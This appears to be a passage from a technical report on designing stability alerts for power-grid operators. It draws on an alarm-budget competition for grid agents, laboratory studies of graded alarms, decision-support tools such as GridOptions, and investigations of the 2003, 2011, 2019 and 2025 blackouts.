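Other tools use language models. EPRI's aLLarMa, introduced in the first section, answers operators' questions about alarms. EPRI's *Real Time Operations* describes it as a prototype that the institute planned to apply to real data in 2025. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents SEA-IT, an alarm dashboard from an American national laboratory. Its AI model runs on the power company's own computers because grid security rules discourage using cloud services. Choi gives no test results.

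Like grouping, summaries can leave out the one important message. A company could reduce this risk by sending confirmed alerts about insecure states directly to the operator and using summaries only for background information.

### A competition with an attention budget

Most of these methods reduce the number of alarms after the alarms have been designed. Designers could instead train a monitor from the start to account for operators' limited attention. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested this idea and attracted 100 participants.

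Participants submitted agents, programs that run a simulated grid by switching lines and redispatching generation. The grid was about a third of a standard 118-node test network, and the agents acted every five minutes. An automated opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. Overloaded lines also tripped if the agent did not relieve them in time, and the agent failed if any customers lost supply. The danger was therefore cascading overloads rather than loss of synchronism or other dynamic instability.

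An agent could warn an imaginary operator that it was about to fail, and had to name one of three areas as the source of the trouble. The rules limited these alarms with an attention budget:

- Each alarm cost 1 unit.
- The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3.
- An agent with less than 1 unit could not send an alarm.

An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, then had to wait 16 hours before sending another. Over the long run, it could send at most 1.5 a day. The example monitor's 17 alerts a day would far exceed this limit. Even with a threshold that lowered its recall to 70 per cent, it would raise 2.8 a day.

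An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the failure. Anything later would have left the operator too little time to study the problem, and the organisers considered anything earlier too unselective. The ideal was 35 minutes. The published formula for a valid alarm is

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − lead time| / 25) × area factor,

where the area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200, and a week without a failure scored 100. This alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

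The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failed scenarios, and the runner-up in four of its eight. The published scores fit a version of the formula that squares the fraction, and they imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area.

The winner did better partly because it sent an alarm only after searching up to four steps ahead and finding no action that would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted more quickly to any overload and had less than 1 unit of its alarm budget left 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for the winner. In one January scenario, the runner-up sent its last alarm more than an hour before the failure and had no budget left for another. Many of the other missed warnings came when the opponent disconnected an important line and the grid failed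 within minutes.

Both agents still sent many alarms that were not followed by a failure. Judging by their daily rates and how long they survived, the winner sent about 83 over the test and the runner-up about 106. Some of these may have been reasonable warnings of trouble that the agent then fixed. But apart from the budget, agents had little reason to avoid false alarms, because the scoring gave 100 points for a week without a failure however many they sent.

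Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios. The first rule sent an alarm if a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, and sent an alarm if this would cause a large enough overload.

| Agent | Valid alarms with the first rule | Valid alarms with the second rule |
|---|---|---|
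| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Uses simulation to choose actions | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Looking ahead to the next outage helped both agents, which supports screening before a fault. The rules worked less well with the more capable agent because they wasted its alarm budget on many problems that it solved itself. A grid monitor could waste alerts in the same way if it doesn't account for automatic equipment that will correct a problem without the operator's help.

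No operators took part in the competition. Its designers chose how much attention an alarm uses, how quickly attention recovers and the ideal warning time, and a real operator's attention may work quite differently. In the model, a useful alarm uses as much attention as a false one, and other control-room alarms use none. The results show that agents can learn to ration their alarms, but they don't establish that 1.5 a day is the right number.

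### From the competition to AINETUS

The European research project AI4REALNET continues this work for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and its partners include the grid operators TenneT and RTE, the French operator where several of the competition's organisers worked. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's progress report to September 2025, describes better prediction of failures using graph neural networks, which are models that follow the connections in a network.

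*AINETUS*, by Bessa, describes the project's grid software, an open-source package of the same name that combines Grid2Op, the simulator used in the competition, with AI agents and a screen for operators. Its alarm functions predict when an agent will fail and estimate how uncertain its forecasts are. The operator sees notices about risks next to suggested actions. Bessa does not list an attention budget among the alarm functions, so a company using the package would still need to decide how many notices its operators could handle.

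The project's evaluation plan, which has 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, also includes procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust when they use the software. Bessa's schedule called for the partners to integrate the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and to publish the last planned release in March 2027.

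## What the alert should say and show

Even if operators receive only a few alerts a day, they can't act on one unless it shows what is wrong and what they could do about it. A monitor's raw output, such as a score of 0.87 for contingency 417, shows neither.

### The contents of a stability alert

A usable alert should cover which contingency is dangerous, where it is, how thin the margin is, how sure the monitor is, how much time remains, what evidence supports the alert and which actions are open. The two alerts below are invented, and both describe the same state. One of the lines connecting a power station called Eastbank to the grid is out for maintenance, and a fault on another would now make Eastbank's generators lose synchronism. A poor alert might read:

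> HIGH RISK: CTG_0417, BUS 30125, SCORE 0.87

A good one might read:

| Part | Text of the alert |
|---|---|
| Contingency | Short circuit on Eastbank–Norrby line 2 |
| Place and consequence | Close to Eastbank power station, whose generators would lose synchronism |
| Margin | 8 milliseconds too short (critical clearing time 92, breakers need 100) |
| Certainty | Full simulation at 14:06 confirmed the danger |
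| Time | Insecure now; a storm due at 15:00 will make this fault more likely |
| Evidence | Since 13:30, line 1 has been out for maintenance and Eastbank's output has risen by 60 megawatts |
| Option A | Lower Eastbank from 500 to 400 megawatts: takes 10 minutes, start by 14:50, new critical clearing time 118 |
| Option B | Return line 1 to service: takes 45 minutes, start by 14:15, new critical clearing time 150 |

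An operator would have to look up both codes to use the poor version. A bus number labels a node in the engineers' network model, and operators in an American trial complained about such numbers. The score could be the chance that the state is insecure, the chance of a blackout, or something else.

The good version gives the latest time to start each action. Option B has the larger margin, but the operator has only nine minutes to choose it and could easily miss that deadline if the alert mentioned only the storm. The evidence also lets the operator catch mistakes. If line 1 had returned to service at 14:00, the operator would know that the monitor was using old data.

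The American alarm dashboard SEA-IT would include some of the same information. Slides from the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) show messages with a location, a priority and the time available for action. When the frequency is falling, for instance, the tool proposes a redispatch and displays a yes-or-no question for the operator. For a possible energy shortage, it displays its reasons and the official procedure. A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but it leaves out the alternatives and any evidence against the proposal.

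### Experiments on graded alarms

One way to show how likely a danger is could be to grade the monitor's alerts. Unlike a two-state alarm, which is either on or off, a likelihood alarm has at least one level in between. It usually shows an amber "warning" for a possible danger and a red "alarm" for a probable one. These levels differ from the priorities in the previous section, because a danger can be almost certain without being urgent.

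Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared the two designs using the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Their 60 participants worked with either a two-state or a three-state alarm, and half of each group could check alerts against the raw data. Each system raised alerts for 68 of 100 containers, and about 43 per cent of these alerts were justified. The three-state system divided its alerts into 16 alarms, 88 per cent of them justified, and 52 warnings, 29 per cent of them justified.

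| Response | Two-state alarms | Three-state alarms | Three-state warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, when checking was impossible | About 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Acted without checking, when checking was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked, when checking was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When participants could not check, those with the three-state system made fewer wrong decisions. This advantage disappeared when they could check, and both groups made few mistakes. The three-state group also did better at their other task, ordering chemicals, whether or not they could check. According to the published summary, checking slowed this task only for people with two-state alarms, but this difference between the systems was not statistically significant.

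Participants trusted the three-state system more than the two-state one. Among those who could check, however, trust in the three-state system fell during the session, while trust in the two-state system rose. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people with the three-state system mostly checked warnings, which usually turned out to be false. Grid operators' trust could fall in the same way if they mainly investigate weak alerts.

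In a second experiment, reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested whether more levels would help. They gave 44 students a two-, three- or four-state alarm system and no way to check it.

| System | Type of alert | Number | Share justified | Number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-state | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
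| Three-state | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-state | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-state | Stronger warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-state | Weaker warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four states and the most with two. The graded systems reduced unnecessary repairs but did not significantly reduce missed faults, which Wiczorek and colleagues consider the more serious error. Students still ignored most alerts that were usually false, so grading moved the cry-wolf effect to these warnings without removing it.

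The benefit of four states might have come simply from a stricter threshold, since students treated the weaker warnings almost like a green light. A later experiment at the same university supported this explanation. It tested a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold, so that 69 per cent of its alarms were justified. Participants using it acted on nearly all of its alarms and missed fewer faults than participants using any other system, although the alarm itself missed more.

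Other results are also mixed. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that likelihood alarms were no better than two-state alarms when checking was more costly. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that student pilots in a simulated cockpit gained nothing from a third alert level.

### Three-state alarms in a simulated nuclear plant

A study from Idaho shows the appeal and the danger of intermediate warnings. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) had 60 students control water level, flow and temperature in a simplified plant. On a second screen, the students watched for two nuclear-plant faults, a broken steam line and a ruptured steam-generator tube. If both occurred, the broken steam line could make the indicators for the ruptured tube misleading.

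The four groups of students had either a two-state or a three-state alarm for each fault. Half of the two-state alarms were correct. With three states, 90 per cent of alarms and 10 per cent of warnings were correct. Students could ignore an alert or acknowledge it, which opened the indicators for that fault. They worked for two half-hour sessions, and the researchers analysed the second.

The scores below measure how well students distinguished real faults from false alarms. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

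| Task | Two-state alarm | Three-state alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to steam-line alerts | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Diagnosing the steam-line fault | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Diagnosing the tube fault | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The first row overstates the benefit because the scoring counted each acknowledged false alarm as a mistake, even though it makes sense to open the indicators every time when a two-state alarm is right half the time. The gains in diagnosis are smaller but more meaningful. Ragsdale and colleagues also report that students trusted the three-state alarms more.

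However, students tended not to respond to warnings, so they did not look at the indicators. When only the steam-line fault had a three-state alarm, many students never confirmed whether the steam line had broken, which made the tube alarm harder to interpret. A grid operator who ignores a weak warning about one corridor might similarly lack information needed to understand the next alert.

### What graded alarms would mean for a grid monitor

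None of these experiments used grid operators, and all of them had far more real faults than a grid has insecure states. Suppose the example monitor from the earlier sections raises an alarm at the threshold with 80 per cent recall and a warning at the threshold with 95 per cent recall. It would send about four alarms a day, just over half of them justified, and about 13 warnings a day, only 3 per cent of them justified. The students acted on just one of 34 warnings when 18 per cent were justified, so operators would probably ignore nearly all of the monitor's warnings.

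It would be better to send the weaker warnings to a simulator and show the operator only those it confirms. Thirteen extra simulations a day add little computing load.

### Showing a probability

A monitor could also show a percentage instead of a colour. The percentages would have to be calibrated, meaning that simulation later confirms about one in five of the alerts marked "20 per cent". Engineers need many alerts to test this, because even with perfect calibration, anywhere from 12 to 28 out of 100 such alerts could easily be confirmed. Alerts from the same afternoon also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the result even less certain.

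The display also has to make clear what the percentage refers to. Suppose an operating state of the grid has an 80 per cent chance of being insecure against a fault that happens once a year on average. The chance that the fault occurs in the next hour and destabilises the grid is about 1 in 11,000. An operator who took "80 per cent" for the chance of a blackout might respond far too drastically.

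Operators are likely to dismiss a warning they should act on when misses are much more harmful than false alarms, because a small probability can then justify action. If a miss is 10 times as harmful, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. Many people would presumably find a 9 per cent chance reassuring. The alert should therefore show the threshold next to the estimate, for example "12 per cent chance of insecurity; company policy is to act above 9 per cent".

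Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display of this kind for computer-security analysts, who decide whether to escalate or close each alert about a possible attack. They compared three rules on recorded network traffic, using two detection models and counting a missed attack as 10 times as costly as a false alarm:

| Model | Rule for escalating | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
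|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated probability of at least 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Score of at least 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Score of at least 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
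| Random forest | Calibrated probability of at least 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

No analysts took part. The 0.7 rule represents people who see an uncalibrated score and escalate only when it looks high, and the 0.09 rule represents people who follow the recommendation exactly. The results show how much a well-chosen threshold can save, but not whether people would adopt it if they saw it on a screen. The third rule changes both the calibration and the threshold, so their separate effects can't be determined from the table.

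The proposed display also marks probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 as highly uncertain and recommends escalating them as a precaution. The recommendation changes nothing, because these probabilities are already above the 0.09 threshold for escalation. The "uncertain" label could mislead analysts, since at this cost ratio the hard decisions are those near 0.09. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to test the display on 25 graduate students and 15 security professionals.

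The alarm experiments do not fill this gap. In the studies by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, participants lost two points for a missed fault and two for an unnecessary repair, so acting made sense only when a fault was more likely than not. Under this scoring, students were right to ignore warnings that were justified 29 per cent of the time. If a missed fault had lost them ten times as many points as an unnecessary repair, they should have acted on every one of these warnings.

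Günzler and Manzey describe an asymmetry also seen in the earlier plant experiments. People accept a little uncertainty when they follow an alarm, but not when they contradict it. Operators who see a 5 per cent chance of insecurity may therefore still want to check. Checking is useful if a simulation takes a minute, but it takes a lot of time if they have to investigate by hand.

### Whether explanations help

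Operators can't judge from a probability whether the monitor has made a mistake in a particular case. An explanation might help them do so, and there are three main kinds.

With a readable decision tree, like the example in the first section, an operator could object that one of the tests used an hour-old measurement. This works only if the tree is small and is itself the model that raised the alert. A simple tree that imitates a neural network may not show why the network raised the alert.

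The alert can show similar past cases, such as those from the Slovenian archive, for operators to compare with the present state. It should also show how each case differs from the present, because a case that looks similar may differ in something important, such as which generators were running.

Feature attributions divide a score among the model's inputs. Suppose a monitor's average score is 0.05 and the present state scores 0.60. An attribution method such as SHAP might assign 0.35 of the difference to the corridor flow, 0.15 to a line outage and 0.05 to low inertia. These shares can help an operator find a faulty measurement. But they reflect how the model uses its inputs, so changing the input with the largest share may not make the grid secure. For example, if two measurements usually rise together, the model may rely on the one that has no physical effect.

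All three kinds of explanation can help an operator find bad data or an unsuitable comparison, but none can reveal an error that the model learned from its simulator. Explanations can also make a wrong estimate more persuasive. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite earlier research in which people placed too much trust in models that seemed easy to interpret, even when the predictions were unreliable. They therefore treat explanations as additional context, not as the main sign of whether to trust an alert.

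There is too little evidence to say which kind of explanation would work best in a control room. A new simulation is a better check on a stability alert than any explanation, because it tests the model's estimate instead of describing how the model reached it. Explanations are more useful for showing operators what has changed on the grid and where a remedy might work.

### Showing several options in GridOptions

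TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has a control-room tool, GridOptions, that gives operators alternatives. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe its first version in *GridOptions Tool*. The tool deals with congestion, not with stability after a fault. It looks for ways to relieve overloads by changing how lines connect inside substations, which costs much less than redispatch.

In the first version, operators used it on the evening before each operating day, for a part of the grid with nine controllable substations. It worked in several steps:

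1. It estimated the line loadings for all permitted substation layouts and every time step of the next day, with and without an outage.
2. It kept the layouts that stayed within limits for the longest periods.
3. It combined them into plans for the whole day, giving different weights to line loading, the number of switching operations and the complexity of the layout.
4. It selected about 20 to 30 plans that differed in these respects and checked them with the company's usual power-flow software.

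The operator sees the plans in a table, with the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open connections for each time step. Loadings above the warning limits appear in yellow or red. From the table, the operator can open a list of overloaded lines or a drawing of the substation in the style of the main control system. The table always includes the option of leaving everything connected, which operators prefer when it is feasible. One plan may remove all overloads but require several switching operations, while another leaves a slight overload and needs only one. The operator chooses, and may know things that the tool does not take into account.

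Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe "evaluative AI" in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. It gives operators evidence for and against a range of options instead of recommending one to accept or reject. They argue that this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI. This is plausible, because comparing options forces operators to consider the weaknesses of each, but it still needs testing.

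The main evaluation of GridOptions, an AI-based decision-support tool, did not test whether operators would notice poor advice, because it included no case in which the tool gave any. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied all eight senior operators who used the tool. Each worked through 11 small tasks, and nobody failed any of them, although four operators needed some help. The average score for trust and acceptance was 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated the tool's usability, at 92 out of 100, and reported practically no workload, but the researchers had picked two of them for their excellent results in the first round.

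Operators also can't choose a plan that the tool has not found. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds all the best compromises within set limits on switching and complexity. On a heavily congested day on the Dutch grid, it found plans with little switching and no overloads that another search method had missed. The paper does not compare it with GridOptions, which, like that other method, searches only a sample of the possible weightings.

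Groeneveld and colleagues point out that a plan without overloads in their calculation may still have problems with voltage or dynamic stability. A stability alert that offers several options would therefore need a dynamic simulation of each option under each dangerous contingency. Two options and 12 contingencies would require 24 simulations, which would take about three minutes on eight processors if each takes a minute.

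### Adapting the display to the time available

Three minutes is acceptable when the operator has an hour, but not when the operator has five minutes. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose changing how the operator and the AI work together according to the time left. They observed TenneT operators in two sessions, asking them to think aloud, and found that their decisions depended strongly on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. From this they designed three ways of working, again for congestion:

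| When | Uncertainty | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Low | Limits the search to one region and a few minutes | One plan to carry out at once |
| Later the same day | Medium | Weighs cost against risk and refines the AI's proposals | A series of actions to take as conditions change |
| Day ahead | High | Compares forecasts and looks for patterns | Groups of plans for different forecasts |

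In the real-time example, the AI reports an unexpected outage and how urgent it is. The operator looks at existing plans for that outage, then requests a quick calculation of what a second outage would do, limited to the affected region and to less than five minutes. The AI shows the results with their advantages and disadvantages, and the operator picks one. In the same-day example, the operator adopts a series of plans and sets the system to alert them if new forecasts show that the plans will no longer be enough.

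Koster and colleagues built a prototype screen from these ideas, but they did not measure whether operators decided faster or better with it. The principle would still suit stability alerts. With an hour left, the operator could compare two or three simulated options, as in the invented Eastbank alert. With five minutes left, the alert should begin with one action that engineers have already tested for that contingency, with the alternatives one click away. Engineers would have to prepare these actions in advance, because a search that takes most of the five minutes would leave too little time to act.

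## How grid operators have responded to warnings in blackouts and trials

Little direct evidence exists on how grid operators respond to warnings. Most of it comes from official investigations of blackouts and other disturbances, and the rest from a few small trials of decision aids. Investigators can reconstruct almost minute by minute what operators knew and did when real customers were at risk. But they mostly study days that went wrong, so their reports can't show how often operators respond well. They also know how each day ended, which makes the important warning easier for them to pick out than it was for the operators at the time.

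The table covers the main warnings in four events. The warnings came from ordinary alarms, measurements and simulations, and none of the accounts mentions a machine-learning monitor.

| Event | Warning | What became of it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2003, Ohio | Alarms for lost lines | Absent, because the alarm software had failed | About an hour after the first line loss |
| September 2011, a Californian power company | A calculation that losing one transformer would overload another | Unseen | 44 minutes before a line tripped, under 40 seconds afterwards |
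| September 2011, the regional coordinator | An alarm for the lost line | Seen, but misread as a brief outage | 11 minutes |
| January 2019, eastern North America | An oscillation across the whole grid | Seen, but grid operators could not confirm its source | No clear deadline; it lasted 18 minutes |
| April 2025, Spain | Two oscillations | Seen and successfully damped | Each lasted 3 to 5 minutes |
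| April 2025, Spain | A fast rise in voltage | Came too late for manual switching | About a minute before the first large trip |

### August 2003: alarms that stopped without notice

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, on the grid of the power company FirstEnergy.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, a FirstEnergy operator was concerned about low voltage as early as 13:13, before the alarms failed. The operator asked for more reactive power, which generators can supply to raise voltage. Dispatchers considered the voltages low but similar to past levels.

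According to BTW Media, which draws on the Task Force's final report, FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software failed at about 14:14. The grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, and the company lost its first high-voltage line at 15:05:41, when the line touched a tree. Line losses and falling voltage continued for roughly another hour before the failure became an uncontrollable cascade.

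The missing alarms probably made little difference for the first 50 minutes, but operators needed them during the next hour. Nothing on their screens showed that the alarms had stopped, so an empty alarm list looked as it would on a quiet day.

The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. But the company "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system".

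Working alarms might not have prevented the 2003 blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes it to decisions, actions and failures to act by the people and organisations involved, and does not treat the failed alarm software as a cause in itself. Operators would still have had to decide to cut off customers in a large city, and nobody knows whether they would have done so in time.

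The event fits the laboratory finding that people take an absence of alerts as a sign that all is well. It is also the best real example of why a monitor's results need an expiry time, since a monitor that has stopped working also sends no alerts.

### September 2011: a result that nobody was watching

The blackout of 8 September 2011 is the closest precedent for a machine-learning monitor, because software had calculated the danger before any fault occurred. The blackout left about 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California. The US energy regulator and the North American reliability body investigated it jointly (FERC and NERC, 2012).

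The warning appeared at the Imperial Irrigation District, a power company in the Californian desert. Its contingency analysis software repeatedly calculated the effect of losing each listed piece of equipment. This was a static check for overloads, not a simulation of stability. At about 14:43, the software showed that if one of two transformers at the Coachella Valley substation failed, the load on the other would rise to about 139 per cent of its normal rating, above the 127 per cent at which automatic protection would disconnect it.

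The operator didn't see this result. Operators at the company did not keep the display visible, and the software's alarms made no sound.

At 15:27:39, 44 minutes later, a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona tripped after a technician accidentally skipped a step while isolating equipment. The warning had been about a different contingency, but this one overloaded the same transformers. Part of the line's power shifted onto the company's network, and the load on both transformers rose to 130 per cent. Protection disconnected both in less than 40 seconds. After the first three seconds, the load was beyond the range of the meters, so the operators could no longer read it correctly. The whole disturbance lasted 11 minutes.

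The operator therefore had 44 minutes to act before the fault and almost no time after it. FERC and NERC calculated that one possible remedy, generating 600 megawatts more near the Imperial Valley substation and 600 megawatts less in Arizona, would have limited the transformers' load after the line fault to 111 per cent, below the level at which they tripped.

#### Whether seeing the result would have helped

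Even with a visible display, the company might not have acted before a fault. FERC and NERC write in a footnote that there is no indication it would have, whatever the results showed. Its practice was to wait until one transformer failed and then start local generators before the second tripped.

On most days that summer, this plan would have left just enough time. The investigators found at least two days on which it would have been too slow: 8 September and an earlier day when no transformer failed.

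Waiting had therefore never gone wrong, even on a day when it was unsafe. Operators of a learned monitor would face the same problem, because most justified alerts are not followed by an incident. An alert that only marked the state as insecure would probably have looked much the same on 8 September as on days when the plan was adequate. The important difference was how much time the operator would have to act after a transformer failed. An alert that included this time would have shown that the usual plan could not work, though the operator might still have followed it out of habit.

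The company's neighbour, the Western Area Power Administration's Lower Colorado office, had no contingency results because its software had stopped working more than 30 minutes before the line tripped. The office told nobody about the failure. The regional reliability coordinator's software showed several dangerous contingencies in the office's area, but the coordinator did not know that the office could no longer see them.

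Ordinary flow limits gave no warning either, because two minutes before the fault the two main routes into the blackout area carried 59 and 78 per cent of their permitted flow. The investigators concluded that these limits were invalid for the state of the grid at the time.

They also found that the coordinator's contingency software set the impedance of the Coachella Valley transformers at half the value in the region's planning model. This changed the calculated load on the transformers by about 16 per cent. Engineers who trained a machine-learning monitor on the wrong model would have built the error into the monitor.

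#### An outage that looked brief

The coordinator saw an alarm for the lost line and promptly called the line's operator, Arizona Public Service. Its staff said they would restore the line within minutes.

They were wrong, because the alternating voltages at the two ends of the open line had moved too far out of step for it to be reconnected safely. Arizona Public Service's operators could not see this difference until later, and the investigators found there wouldn't have been enough generation available to reduce it to the permitted level.

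The coordinator expected the line to be back in service in five or ten minutes and took no specific action on the other main route into San Diego, where the flow had risen by 84 per cent. It gave no orders to any company during the 11 minutes. The alarm was correct and the coordinator responded quickly, but both control rooms misjudged how long the outage would last.

The coordinator's staff were also overloaded. Each of its two offices had two operators on duty, one to watch the grid in real time and one to run studies. After the line tripped, many alarms sounded, and the real-time operator struggled to decide which to follow. The second operator stopped running studies to answer the telephone and help watch the grid.

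The alarm system already had eight priority categories, and only the top two made a sound. Alarms for the Coachella Valley transformers were in the second. Prioritizing alarms did not prevent the overload, perhaps because a regional disturbance sets off many important alarms at once. FERC and NERC treat the staffing level as a concern but do not conclude that more operators would have stopped the cascade.

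### January 2019: an oscillation without a known source

In the middle of the night on 11 January 2019, at 08:44 UTC, the output of a power station in Florida began to swing by about 200 megawatts every four seconds. The loose connection mentioned earlier made the station's controls respond to an imbalance that did not exist, so they kept closing and reopening the turbine's steam valves. The swings spread across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, and lasted about 18 minutes.

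NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) shows that the operators had a warning. Some reliability coordinators saw the oscillation with tools that use PMU data, others saw it in ordinary SCADA measurements, and some learned of it from power stations whose generators had started to swing.

Most of the coordinators' tools could not locate the source of the oscillation. The hotline that connects all the coordinators was out of order after an earlier call, so they had to telephone each other one at a time, which slowed them down and spread some wrong information. They confirmed the source only several hours after the oscillation had ended.

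Grid operators' actions did not help. One organisation took generators off the automatic control that balances supply and demand, but this had no effect on the oscillation. Several others were considering shutting down large generators for safety when the swings began to subside. This would have removed healthy generators from the grid and left the faulty one running.

At the power station, by contrast, an alarm had gone off showing that the controls were responding to a supposed imbalance, but the staff could not see it. They did see alarms for a lost voltage measurement and for the position of the turbine shaft, and they noticed the valves opening and closing. The organisation responsible for balancing the area asked them several times whether anything was wrong. They could not find the cause or regain control, and finally shut the turbine down by hand, which ended the oscillation.

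An alert based only on damping could have suggested the wrong remedy. During the event, one monitoring system estimated a damping ratio of 0.16 per cent, far below the usual limits of 3 to 5 per cent. But the grid's own damping was healthy, as NERC found when it measured 12.9 per cent for the natural mode at almost the same frequency after the turbine stopped. An operator who believed the first figure might have reduced long-distance transfers instead of stopping the turbine in Florida, which was the direct remedy.

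The event also left little basis for judging how urgent the response was. Voltage swings at one substation doubled from about 4 to 8 kilovolts while the turbine's own swings stayed constant, and NERC could not explain why.

NERC later surveyed 11 utilities. Most had been aware of the oscillation to some extent, but few had acted. NERC concluded that operators needed better guidance on what to do. The survey was small and informal, so it can't show how operators across the grid would respond to the next oscillation.

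Tools for detecting such events have since improved. Berkeley Lab's *Eastern Interconnection Situational Awareness Monitoring System (ESAMS)* describes a real-time notification system that researchers demonstrated in early 2022. One of the system's daily reports lists a forced oscillation in December 2021 that lasted 36 minutes, twice as long as the one in 2019, so detecting an oscillation evidently doesn't guarantee that somebody will stop it quickly.

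### April 2025: a correct response with a side effect

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is the hardest of the four to classify, because operators noticed the first problem and solved it. A panel of European experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's final report.

The grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. From 12:03 to 12:08, power swung at 0.63 cycles per second, mostly within Spain and Portugal. The panel traced this forced oscillation to power-electronic converters in southern Spain. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22, the Iberian Peninsula swung against eastern Europe in a slower, natural oscillation of about 0.2 cycles per second.

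Spanish and French operators responded with measures from a common protocol. They reduced exports from Spain to France, switched the direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power level and reconnected lines inside Spain. Bialek counts ten reconnected 400-kilovolt lines.

The measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. With more lines connected and less power exported, each line carried less. Lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded but produce it when lightly loaded, which pushes the voltage up. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations.

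ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the measures as successful and notes that the voltage stayed within its permitted range. By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and voltages were below 420 kilovolts. The remaining events leading to the blackout took less than a minute and a half.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
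| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect another 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Many wind and solar plants in Spain had to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When they reduced their output or disconnected, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

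Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large trip, and another 22 seconds before the grid began to lose synchronism. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators in Spain switch reactors by hand, and they did not have enough time to connect it.

#### Whether there was a warning about voltage

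An alarm set at Spain's upper voltage limit, 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid, would have been little help. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kilovolts when overvoltage protection disconnected it. The last reading recorded near Badajoz before the second trip was 434.0 kilovolts.

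Rules that wait for a problem to persist can also miss such a fast event. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (gruizlegal, 2026), which reproduces a section of the final report, applies Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents. High voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds, and in Spain it lasted 16. The earlier oscillations met none of the criteria either. The scale is for reporting incidents afterwards, not for alerting operators, but an alert with the same 30-second delay would not have sounded.

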